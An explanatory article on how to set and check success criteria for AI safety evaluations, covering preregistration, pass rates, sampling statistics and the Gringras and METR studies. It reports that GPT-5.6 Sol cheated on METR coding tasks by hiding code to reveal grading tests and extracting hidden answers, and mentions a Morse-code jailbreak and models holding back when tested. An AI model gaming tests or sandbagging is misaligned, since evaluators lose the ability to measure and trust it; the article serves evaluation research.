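# Pre-specified success criteria for reporting AI safety evaluation results

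## What does it mean to set a success criterion before a test?

AI developers test their models for safety before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. In these tests, called evaluations, testers give the model questions, tasks or hostile requests and score its answers. Regulators, customers and outside researchers then have to decide how much the published results prove, mostly without being able to run the tests themselves. A success criterion is a rule for deciding which results would support the developer's claim and which would not. Some developers and researchers write this rule down before they test, a practice that goes back to the registration of clinical trials. Others publish the results and leave readers to judge them.

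Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not give working help to people who want to break into computer networks. Testers send it 1,000 requests for such help, and it refuses 980 and answers 20 in enough detail to be useful. The developer could report that "the model refused 98% of harmful requests", which readers would probably take as a good result. It could also report the same data as "we said beforehand that we would release the model only if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, and 20 in 1,000 did". Readers would then learn that the success rate was twice the limit the developer had set.

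In the second version, fixing the criterion first shows that nobody changed it after seeing the result, but 1 in 100 could still be the wrong threshold. A hospital whose network is the target might think it far too lax.

### The terms

A claim is the statement that the developer wants the test result to support, and it tends to go beyond what the result supports. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, wants developers to publish the claim that their data support instead of the raw observation. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company.) On Kaur's calculation, zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts supports only the claim that the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, not that the model does no harm, and even the weaker claim assumes that the prompts are independent.

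The metric is the quantity that testers measure, here the share of attempts that succeed. Someone has to define success, and the definition can change the finding. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the same answers, one using a second AI model as judge and the other searching for words that signal a refusal. The word search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

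A threshold is the value that separates met from not met, in this case 1 in 100. The metric, threshold and direction ("fewer than", "at least") together make up the success criterion. AI companies also use the word in "capability threshold", a level of dangerous capability at which a company's published policy requires stronger safeguards. A vague criterion such as "the model will prove robust" is worth little even if it is set before the test, because almost any result could be said to meet it. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes the general point that a test is more informative when the claim is more specific and falsifiable.

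The 98% figure is an aggregate pass rate, which is the share of test items, pooled over tasks or categories, on which the system did what the scorer counts as right. On its own, the figure lacks a threshold. A developer can turn a pass rate into a success criterion by writing down a threshold before the test, such as "at least 99% refused" in the invented case.

A success criterion is pre-specified if it was fixed before the result was known, and post hoc if it was chosen afterward. Post hoc criteria usually mislead through honest error rather than outright fraud. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, finds a benefit in one, and then decides that this outcome was the one that mattered. The researcher may sincerely believe this, because hindsight makes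 a result look more predictable than it was. A safety team that runs five sets of hostile prompts and finds the model strong against one of them could make the same mistake.

Preregistration creates a record that a developer set its success criterion before the test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Research Preregistration 101* describes a date-stamped file in an online archive that nobody can edit. The glossary of FORRT, a group that teaches open research methods, adds that an independent party typically holds the file, so that outsiders can see what changed afterwards. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers must also report all the analyses they planned. Otherwise, a developer could register ten criteria and publish only the two that the model met.

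The term "preregistration" is used more loosely in AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, calls it best practice for AI evaluations in its *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance explains preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluators start to set up the model. A company could do all of this privately, in which case outsiders could not tell that its criterion was pre-specified.

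*PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, asks evaluators to set their success criteria in the first phase, submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect data, and explain every departure from the plan at the end. But Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The US standards agency, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

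### Four conditions

An outsider needs four things to judge the claim from a reported result. A report can omit any one of them and still include the other three, as these invented reports on the chatbot show.

| Condition | A report that fails on this condition alone |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer stated the criterion. | The developer left a sealed rule with a notary and published every transcript, but readers learn only that "the model passed our internal bar". |
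| 2. The developer fixed the criterion before the result. | The developer saw 7 successes in 1,000 attempts and then chose "fewer than 1 in 100". |
| 3. An outsider can recompute the result from the records. | The rule was on a public register in time, but the developer published "0.7%" and kept no transcripts. |
| 4. The criterion bears on the claim. | Rule and transcripts are public, but every request was in plain English, and the claim covers requests in any form. |

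If a result satisfies the first three conditions, an outsider can verify from the records whether the model met the criterion, but the claim may still be false.

Meeting the second condition can oblige researchers to report failures. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning paper, the researchers archived a file of thresholds, test sets and statistics before each measurement, along with a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. Their rules forbade them to lower a threshold after seeing data. None of the three first-stage criteria was met, and the paper lists all three as failures. If the researchers had been free to adjust the thresholds afterwards, they could have reported a more favorable result.

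On the third condition, the International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and how any AI judge graded them. It also advises them to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and the settings. It considers a summary figure such as mean accuracy useful for a headline but insufficient by itself. Recounting the results requires the individual answers, and rerunning the test also requires the settings.

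The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because no timestamp or log can settle it. A reader has to ask what exactly the testers measure and which claim they intend it to support, a question included in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations. Even careful testers can get this wrong, as Gringras did after registering a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. The plan included a set of items meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, but the items turned out to test only the recall of facts about AI, which is not a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old items as a control. Preregistration had not prevented the mistake, but it did let readers see the correction.

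A second real case shows how a safeguard claim can cover more than its test did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after the system's release. A criterion limited to ordinary prompts would have missed this problem, even if it had been public, set before the test and recomputable.

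### Three kinds of claim

Developers make three kinds of claim about what a system can or will do. The first is that a dangerous capability is absent, for example that the model cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen. The second is that a safeguard holds, meaning that the released product will refuse or block dangerous uses even if the model is capable of them. The third is that a useful capability is present, such as writing working software or doing research.

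Evaluators mostly use proxy tasks to show that a dangerous capability is absent. They identify ways the model could cause harm, build tasks that resemble steps towards that harm, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they infer that it probably lacks the capability. Under a template policy from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a developer may regard its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if, among other conditions, the model scores substantially lower than the leading models of early 2024 and human experts on certain inexpensive benchmarks. This rule is set before the test, but "substantially" would need a number before an outsider could apply it.

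The 98% refusal rate bears on the claim that a safeguard holds, but it is no evidence that the model lacks the capability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore separates knowledge, refusal and harm. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them, so a knowledge score alone can overstate the risk. A refusal rate alone can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers.

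The difference matters in practice because safeguards can be removed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that someone who steals a model, or downloads a publicly released one, can easily remove current safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls for results from both before and after the developer adds safeguards. Samadi (2026) warns in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that if a developer emphasizes only the result with safeguards, readers may credit the model with safety that partly comes from the system around it.

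With a useful capability the direction turns round and a high score favours the claim. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), on AI systems that do research, sets out how such a criterion might look. Before the run, the evaluators register the task, the model, its tools and budget, a baseline to beat, the stopping rule and the statistics. The final scores stay sealed until the system's best product has been chosen by the registered rule. The first hurdle is then

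$$\mathrm{LCB}\,[\mu(A^*) - \mu(b)] \ge \delta_{\min}$$

where $\mu(A^*)$ is the average usefulness of the system's product, $\mu(b)$ that of the baseline, and $\delta_{\min}$ the smallest gain that the evaluators agreed beforehand to call useful. LCB stands for lower confidence bound, the cautious end of the range of gains compatible with the data. A lucky run with a wide margin of error does not pass.

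### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. They can reword the prompts, give the model tools, allow it repeated attempts or more computing time, fine-tune it, or build a better scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, tools and memory. A developer who wants to show a useful capability has good reason to work hard at this, but one who wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent has an incentive to do less, because less elicitation keeps the score low. Testers can produce a misleadingly low score without cheating, just by stopping early. Similarly, testing a safeguard with weak attacks makes it look more effective than it is.

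*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. Models that fail with one bare prompt and no tools often succeed with better support.

Kaur puts the value of a failed attempt into a formula. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test procedure brings out the harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. After $n$ independent tries without a harmful result, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

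$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n$$

Suppose testers report a dangerous capability with probability $q_1$ if the model has it and $q_0$ if it doesn't. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, finding nothing in one campaign divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, finding nothing lowers those odds by less than a tenth. If the rates are equal, the result doesn't change the odds at all. Developers using either of the first two procedures could truthfully report that testers "found no dangerous capability".

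To learn $q_1$, testers need to try the procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, without which nobody can judge how much evidence a null result provides. The rate measured on a control does not apply if the model under test detects that it is being tested and holds back, because the procedure will then work less well on that model.

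A criterion of the form "the model scores below X" means little unless the developer also states how hard testers will try to elicit the capability, and sources differ on how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says testers should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. It concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of elicitation remains an open question. The International Network sets a looser standard, asking only for a level relevant to what the test measures, which need not be the model's upper limit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* suggests treating every dangerous-capability result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it.

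Testers can fix a plan in advance and still do elicitation by trial and error if they split the test items into separate sets, as the International Network recommends. They use a handful of items to get a feel for the model's behaviour and typically 70 to 80% of them to tune prompts and settings. They leave the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the tuning is over, and calculate the reported score from these items alone. The testers can therefore spend weeks improving their prompts without seeing the result that they will compare with the criterion.

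## What does an aggregate pass rate tell a reader, and what does it hide?

An aggregate pass rate takes little work to produce once someone has written the test items and an automatic scorer. Testers can run the same items on every new model, so readers can compare the results directly. A pass rate also lets the people who bear the risk decide how much to accept. The invented chatbot in the previous section refused 980 of 1,000 hostile requests. A hospital might tolerate one failure in 10,000 requests and a video game maker one in 20, and each can decide from the 98% pass rate. If the developer had reported only that the chatbot exceeded its limit of one failure in 100, the game maker could not tell whether it also exceeded one in 20.

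Thresholds also exaggerate small differences. A 99% requirement fails a model that refuses 98.9% of requests and passes one that refuses 99.1%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in use. This gives the developer of the failing model a reason to look for a scoring decision that would raise its result by a tenth of a point.

A developer can publish both a rate and a criterion, so this argument is mainly against publishing the verdict alone. It also depends on the rate describing what the reader wants to know. The hospital wants to know how the chatbot handles requests about hospital networks from someone who keeps trying, and the 98% rate may be a poor guide to that.

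### Where the failures lie

Suppose the 1,000 requests fall into 20 categories of 50, one of which covers hospital networks. If the model fails once in each category, it refuses 98% of the requests in each. If all 20 failures are in the hospital category instead, the model refuses 30 of those 50 requests, or 60%, and every request in the other categories. The developer would report an overall refusal rate of 98% in both cases.

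The pooled rate is a weighted average,

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the refusal rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of the test items. The testers choose these shares, sometimes just by collecting whatever prompts are to hand, and real attackers need not follow them. If 30% of attackers went after hospitals, the same model would refuse only 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 100% = 88% of requests. The developer could also get under its limit of 1 in 100 without touching the model, by adding 1,500 requests that the model always refuses. Twenty failures in 2,500 come to 0.8%.

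Separate rates for each category would show this, but they are less precise. With 30 refusals in 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital category runs from about 46% to 72%. Small categories also produce false alarms. If the true failure rate were 2% in every category, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 categories had four or more failures, which means a refusal rate of 92% or lower. One category at 92% is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but chance is not a plausible explanation for all 20 failures falling in one category.

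A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, contrasts an agent that returns results in the wrong format with one that deletes a production database. It recommends that reports include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

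### Repeated attempts

The 98% describes single attempts, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

and it passes one half at the 35th attempt.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the model always answers the same 2% of requests and always refuses the rest. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 50 times still has only a 2% chance of success. A 98% pass rate is therefore compatible with any chance of success between 2% and 64% for this attacker, depending on how the failures are spread over the prompts. An attacker who switches to a different request after every refusal has about a 64% chance whether the failures are independent or confined to the same 2% of requests.

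Testers can tell these situations apart only if they give the model the same item more than once. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times, in a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They stress that a developer can repair a fixed, identifiable set of failures, but has no such target if different tasks fail on each run. They also found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because the set of benchmarks was limited.

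### Repeated samples

Repetition brings a problem of its own, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Suppose the developer's 1,000 results came from 100 prompts with ten samples each. Statisticians correct for the resemblance with a design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

where $n$ is the total number of samples, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between samples from the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if such samples are no more alike than samples from different prompts, and 1 if the model treats a given prompt the same way every time. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

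If the developer ignored the correlation, it would report a refusal rate of 98% with a margin of error that the usual approximation puts at about 0.9 points. The correct margin is about 2 points. The narrower interval excludes 99%, so readers would conclude that the model's true rate fails to meet the developer's limit, while the wider one leaves this open. Taking 100 samples of each existing prompt would raise the effective sample size only from 182 to 198, whereas adding new prompts would raise it in proportion to their number.

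The correction applies if readers want to know about prompts like the ones in the test. Readers who care only about these 100 prompts need a different calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the system's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the larger population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions the testers picked. In the example, the margin of error for the 100 prompts themselves is only about 0.6 points.

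Evaluators often publish one percentage without stating whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a safeguard holds is almost always about requests nobody has sent yet, so it needs the generalized figure, with its wider margin of error.

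### Safety scores under different test conditions

So far, this section has taken each score as given. Gringras measured how much safety scores depend on test conditions. The study used 2,617 items from four benchmarks to test six leading models of February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for truthfulness. The third benchmark, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy.

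Each model was to answer every item in four set-ups. In the baseline, it received the question directly. The other three used scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools such as a calculator;
- multi-agent, in which the same model, under a different prompt, criticises the first answer and the model may then revise it;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and merges the answers.

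After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The excluded records included 2,000 sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The share of safe answers, pooled over models and benchmarks, was 75.9% in the baseline, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The registered plan treated differences of up to 2 points as equivalent, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

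Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points but raised the refusal benchmark score by 8.4. The pooled sycophancy score changed by only 0.4 points, although individual models' scores changed a great deal. A reader with only the aggregate figures would miss these differences and conclude that map-reduce makes models somewhat less safe. Gemini is missing from these results because of the excluded records.

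| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, baseline | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A company planning to run Opus in such a scaffold would learn nothing useful from the bottom row and might take it as reassurance.

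Even one model's score on one benchmark can combine opposite changes. A model earns points on the refusal benchmark both by refusing harmful requests and by answering harmless ones. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Three quarters of the benchmark's requests are harmless, so a model could score higher while answering more of the harmful ones.

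Part of the loss under map-reduce seems to have come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras traced 423 of the partial questions and found signs of answer options in eight. Restoring the options on 200 items recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

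This led to a separate experiment on answer format, in which five models answered 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. The open-ended version raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, but lowered them by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test included for comparison. It also changed which model ranked as least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%) to Opus in open-ended form (75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%). An answer-matching program scored the multiple-choice version and an AI judge scored the open-ended one, so the differences reflect both the question format and the scoring method, and do not show that the models became safer. Gringras froze the design before collecting the data but classes the experiment as exploratory.

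As the previous section mentioned, a word search for refusals would have changed four of five exploratory findings. One finding about DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests was −14.2 points with the word search and +3.6 with the AI judge. Switching from the word search to the judge also cut the apparent rate at which information leaked through the scaffold's intermediate steps from 39.3% to 4.4%. The registered plan specified the AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used the word search.

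### How reliable is a single composite score?

Gringras also asked whether an average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would rank models reliably. The generalizability coefficient $G$ estimates this. In its usual form for such a design it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_{pb}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psb}^2}{n_s n_b}}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models. The other terms measure how much the models' relative standing shifts with the scaffold, the benchmark and the combination of the two. The numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks, $n_s$ and $n_b$, are both four. A value near 1 means other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind would rank the models much as these did. A value near 0 means the ranking depends mostly on which scaffolds and benchmarks the testers picked.

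The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A wide interval is expected because the calculation uses only five models, as Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. The estimate rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to 0.00 with the data before exclusions, and the interval included zero in all three analyses.

The 0.251 does not prove that composite safety scores are unreliable, since the data are also compatible with very good reliability. Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a decision to release a model on a composite whose reliability is this uncertain, which seems right for this mix of benchmarks. The coefficient $G$ also concerns the ranking of models, so it does not address whether one model meets a fixed limit on one benchmark.

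The study has a single author, Gringras, who names several limitations. He built the test software mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With Opus's results excluded, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds lose statistical significance. The scaffolds were simple defaults without the retrieval or memory that commercial products may use. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. The paper also lists departures from the plan, including a sixth model, a different statistical model and a wrong limit on answer length. The main limitation is that the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so nobody yet knows whether tests for dangerous capabilities are as sensitive to format. Gringras has released the code and asks for an independent replication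 using software built with a different model.

### One set of runs, three results

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. In June, METR (2026) set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

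METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

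| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability and counting it as a success can overstate it. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

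METR's standard scoring rule was already in place, so readers have no reason to suspect that METR picked it to suit the result. But the 11.3-hour estimate would have misled them if METR had published it alone. Transformer places that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers could not have spotted the problem from the confidence interval, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is settled. Its upper end is 40 hours, far below both alternative estimates.

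METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It adds that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

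### What better statistics can repair

Several of these defects have statistical remedies that require no threshold. Evaluators can widen the margin of error to allow for clustering, report each category and each model separately, and run every item several times. Keller and colleagues recommend going further and fitting a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows

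$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

where $a_i$ is the ability of the system and $d_j$ the difficulty of the question. The model treats the difficulties as draws from a larger population, which lets it estimate performance on questions outside the test.

On 22 leading models and three benchmarks, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averages, with narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separated two kinds of variation that an average merges: variation between repeated attempts at the same question, and variation between questions. The models scored roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, their results were more consistent across repeated attempts but varied more between questions. Princeton University draws the same kind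 of distinction between fixed and unpredictable failures, and here the two tasks differ in this way even though their pass rates are nearly equal.

These were capability benchmarks, on which models give plenty of right and wrong answers. A safety test with 20 failures in 1,000 requests provides much less information, so the method's results depend more on its assumptions.

Evaluators can also repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of their own choices to show how much the result depends on those choices. Gringras did this with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of treating unreadable answers, and map-reduce lowered the pooled score in all 18. METR's three estimates serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

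Such checks cover only the choices the analyst thought of. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras at first found a 48-point gap between two products. The scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" at the start of long answers as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. The check on combinations had missed the error, which Gringras found by reading the raw answers.

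Someone also has to decide how much a failure on a hospital request should count relative to one on a video game, and whether an attempt that involved cheating is a failure. These choices can't be made by statistics alone, but a developer can state the scoring rule and the weights in advance, even without setting a threshold.

### What the public record leaves out

Readers who want to do these calculations themselves need data that developers and testers seldom publish. *Evaluation Cards* audits published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its abstract counts 101,843 results, while its main text counts 101,955. The audit first checked whether each report gave the minimum needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this meant only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Reports on agents also had to give the harness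 (the software that ran the test), the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum length from 95.6%. For agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing. In 180 cases where developers and outside evaluators had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

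The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The researchers looked for 28 pieces of information about each one, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. Scores were nearly always present, but most of the background needed to interpret them was missing. Because the audit uses public databases and leaderboards, it can miss details that a developer published elsewhere, and it over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

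Outside confirmation was also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of agent benchmarks but only 0.8% of safety benchmarks, so safety results more often come from someone other than the developer. An outside result is better than one from the developer alone, but it is still unconfirmed if no one else has reported a result.

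When several parties reported scores for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Among the 181 groups in which different organizations reported the same metric, the share was 51.9%. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers applied the 5% limit uniformly without allowing for sampling error. Others may come from different prompts or settings, but a reader usually cannot tell the cause because the reports so often omit the settings.

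## How is a criterion written so that a result can be checked against it?

The developer of the invented chatbot promised to release it only if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get hacking help succeeded. Two testers could follow that sentence and reach opposite verdicts. One might send plain English requests and count crashes as refusals, while the other might use the best-known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and exclude crashes from the count. A complete criterion specifies these choices before the test, as this one for the chatbot might:

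| Part | The chatbot's criterion | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot will not give working help with breaking into computer networks. | Readers apply the result to other kinds of misuse. |
| System and safeguards | The release version, with its standard filter on | The developer tests a stricter filter than the one it ships. |
| Task population | Requests drawn at random from a large pool in several languages and encodings | Testers pick requests that the chatbot handles well. |
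| Elicitation effort | Two experienced attackers spend 40 hours tuning jailbreaks on separate requests, then freeze their method. | Weak attacks make the safeguard look strong. |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if two security experts agree that the answer would work. | The developer changes the definition of success after reading the answers. |
| Refusals, crashes, cheating | A refusal is a failed attempt. Testers replace a crashed attempt with a new request. If the chatbot exploits a fault in the test, they report the attempt as a success. | The count depends on what testers do with the awkward cases. |
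| Threshold | 1% of attempts | Any result can pass as good. |
| Sample size | 473 requests, one attempt each | The test is too small to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. |
| Statistical rule | 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, which allows at most one success | A lucky sample passes. |
| Stopping rule | Testers run all 473 attempts before they count successes. | Testers stop when the count looks good. |
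| Action | If the chatbot passes, the developer releases it. If not, the developer improves the filter and retests on new requests. | The developer fails the test and releases the chatbot anyway. |

### The arithmetic of "fewer than 1%"

"Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed" can refer to the attempts in the test or to the chatbot's true rate, which is the share that would succeed if testers could try every request in the population. The claim concerns the true rate. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% doesn't satisfy it, but a test of 1,000 attempts would still produce fewer than 10 successes about 46% of the time.

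The statistical rule limits how often such a chatbot can pass. At 95% confidence, a chatbot with a true rate of 1% or more may pass at most 5% of the time. If the criterion allows no successes in $n$ attempts, a chatbot at 1% passes with probability $0.99^n$, so the developer needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 attempts. If the criterion allows one success, the condition becomes

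$$0.99^n + n\,(0.01)\,(0.99)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

and the smallest $n$ that meets it is 473. The same calculation gives the larger designs below.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

All four designs are equally unlikely to pass a chatbot whose true rate is 1%, but the smaller ones fail more chatbots whose true rates are below 1%. With 299 attempts, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. A chatbot at 0.5% is more likely than not to fail each of the four designs. To give it a roughly 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 2,000 attempts and could allow up to 12 successes. Failing one of the smaller tests is therefore weak evidence that the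 true rate is above 1%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that testers draw each request at random from the population. Repeated samples of the same request would count for less because they aren't independent. Attempts also wouldn't be independent if attackers learned from one and adjusted the next, so the criterion requires them to freeze their method first.

Suppose the developer gets 3 successes in 300 attempts and reports that the chatbot is "99% safe". The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest true rate that the data don't rule out at that confidence level, is about 2.6%, and the corresponding lower bound is about 0.3%. So the result neither supports nor refutes the claim that the rate is below 1%.

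A criterion can specify what happens if a result is inconclusive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example about laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, but a score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has it, and the developer would have to test further.

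### Choices that change the count

Suppose the chatbot crashes on 12 of 299 attempts and refuses the other 287. If the testers count crashes as failed attempts, the chatbot passes the zero-success test. If they drop the crashes, only 287 attempts remain, the upper bound rises to 1.04%, and the chatbot fails. If they count crashes as successes, the success rate is 4%. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also varied with how METR treated cheating.

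Scoring errors also matter when the threshold is this low. If an AI judge misses one success in five, a chatbot with a true success rate of 1.25% passes as often as one with a rate of 1% would under a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals as successes, a chatbot that always refuses fails the 299-attempt test about 78% of the time. The developer should check the judge against human experts before the test and account for the judge's error rates when setting the criterion.

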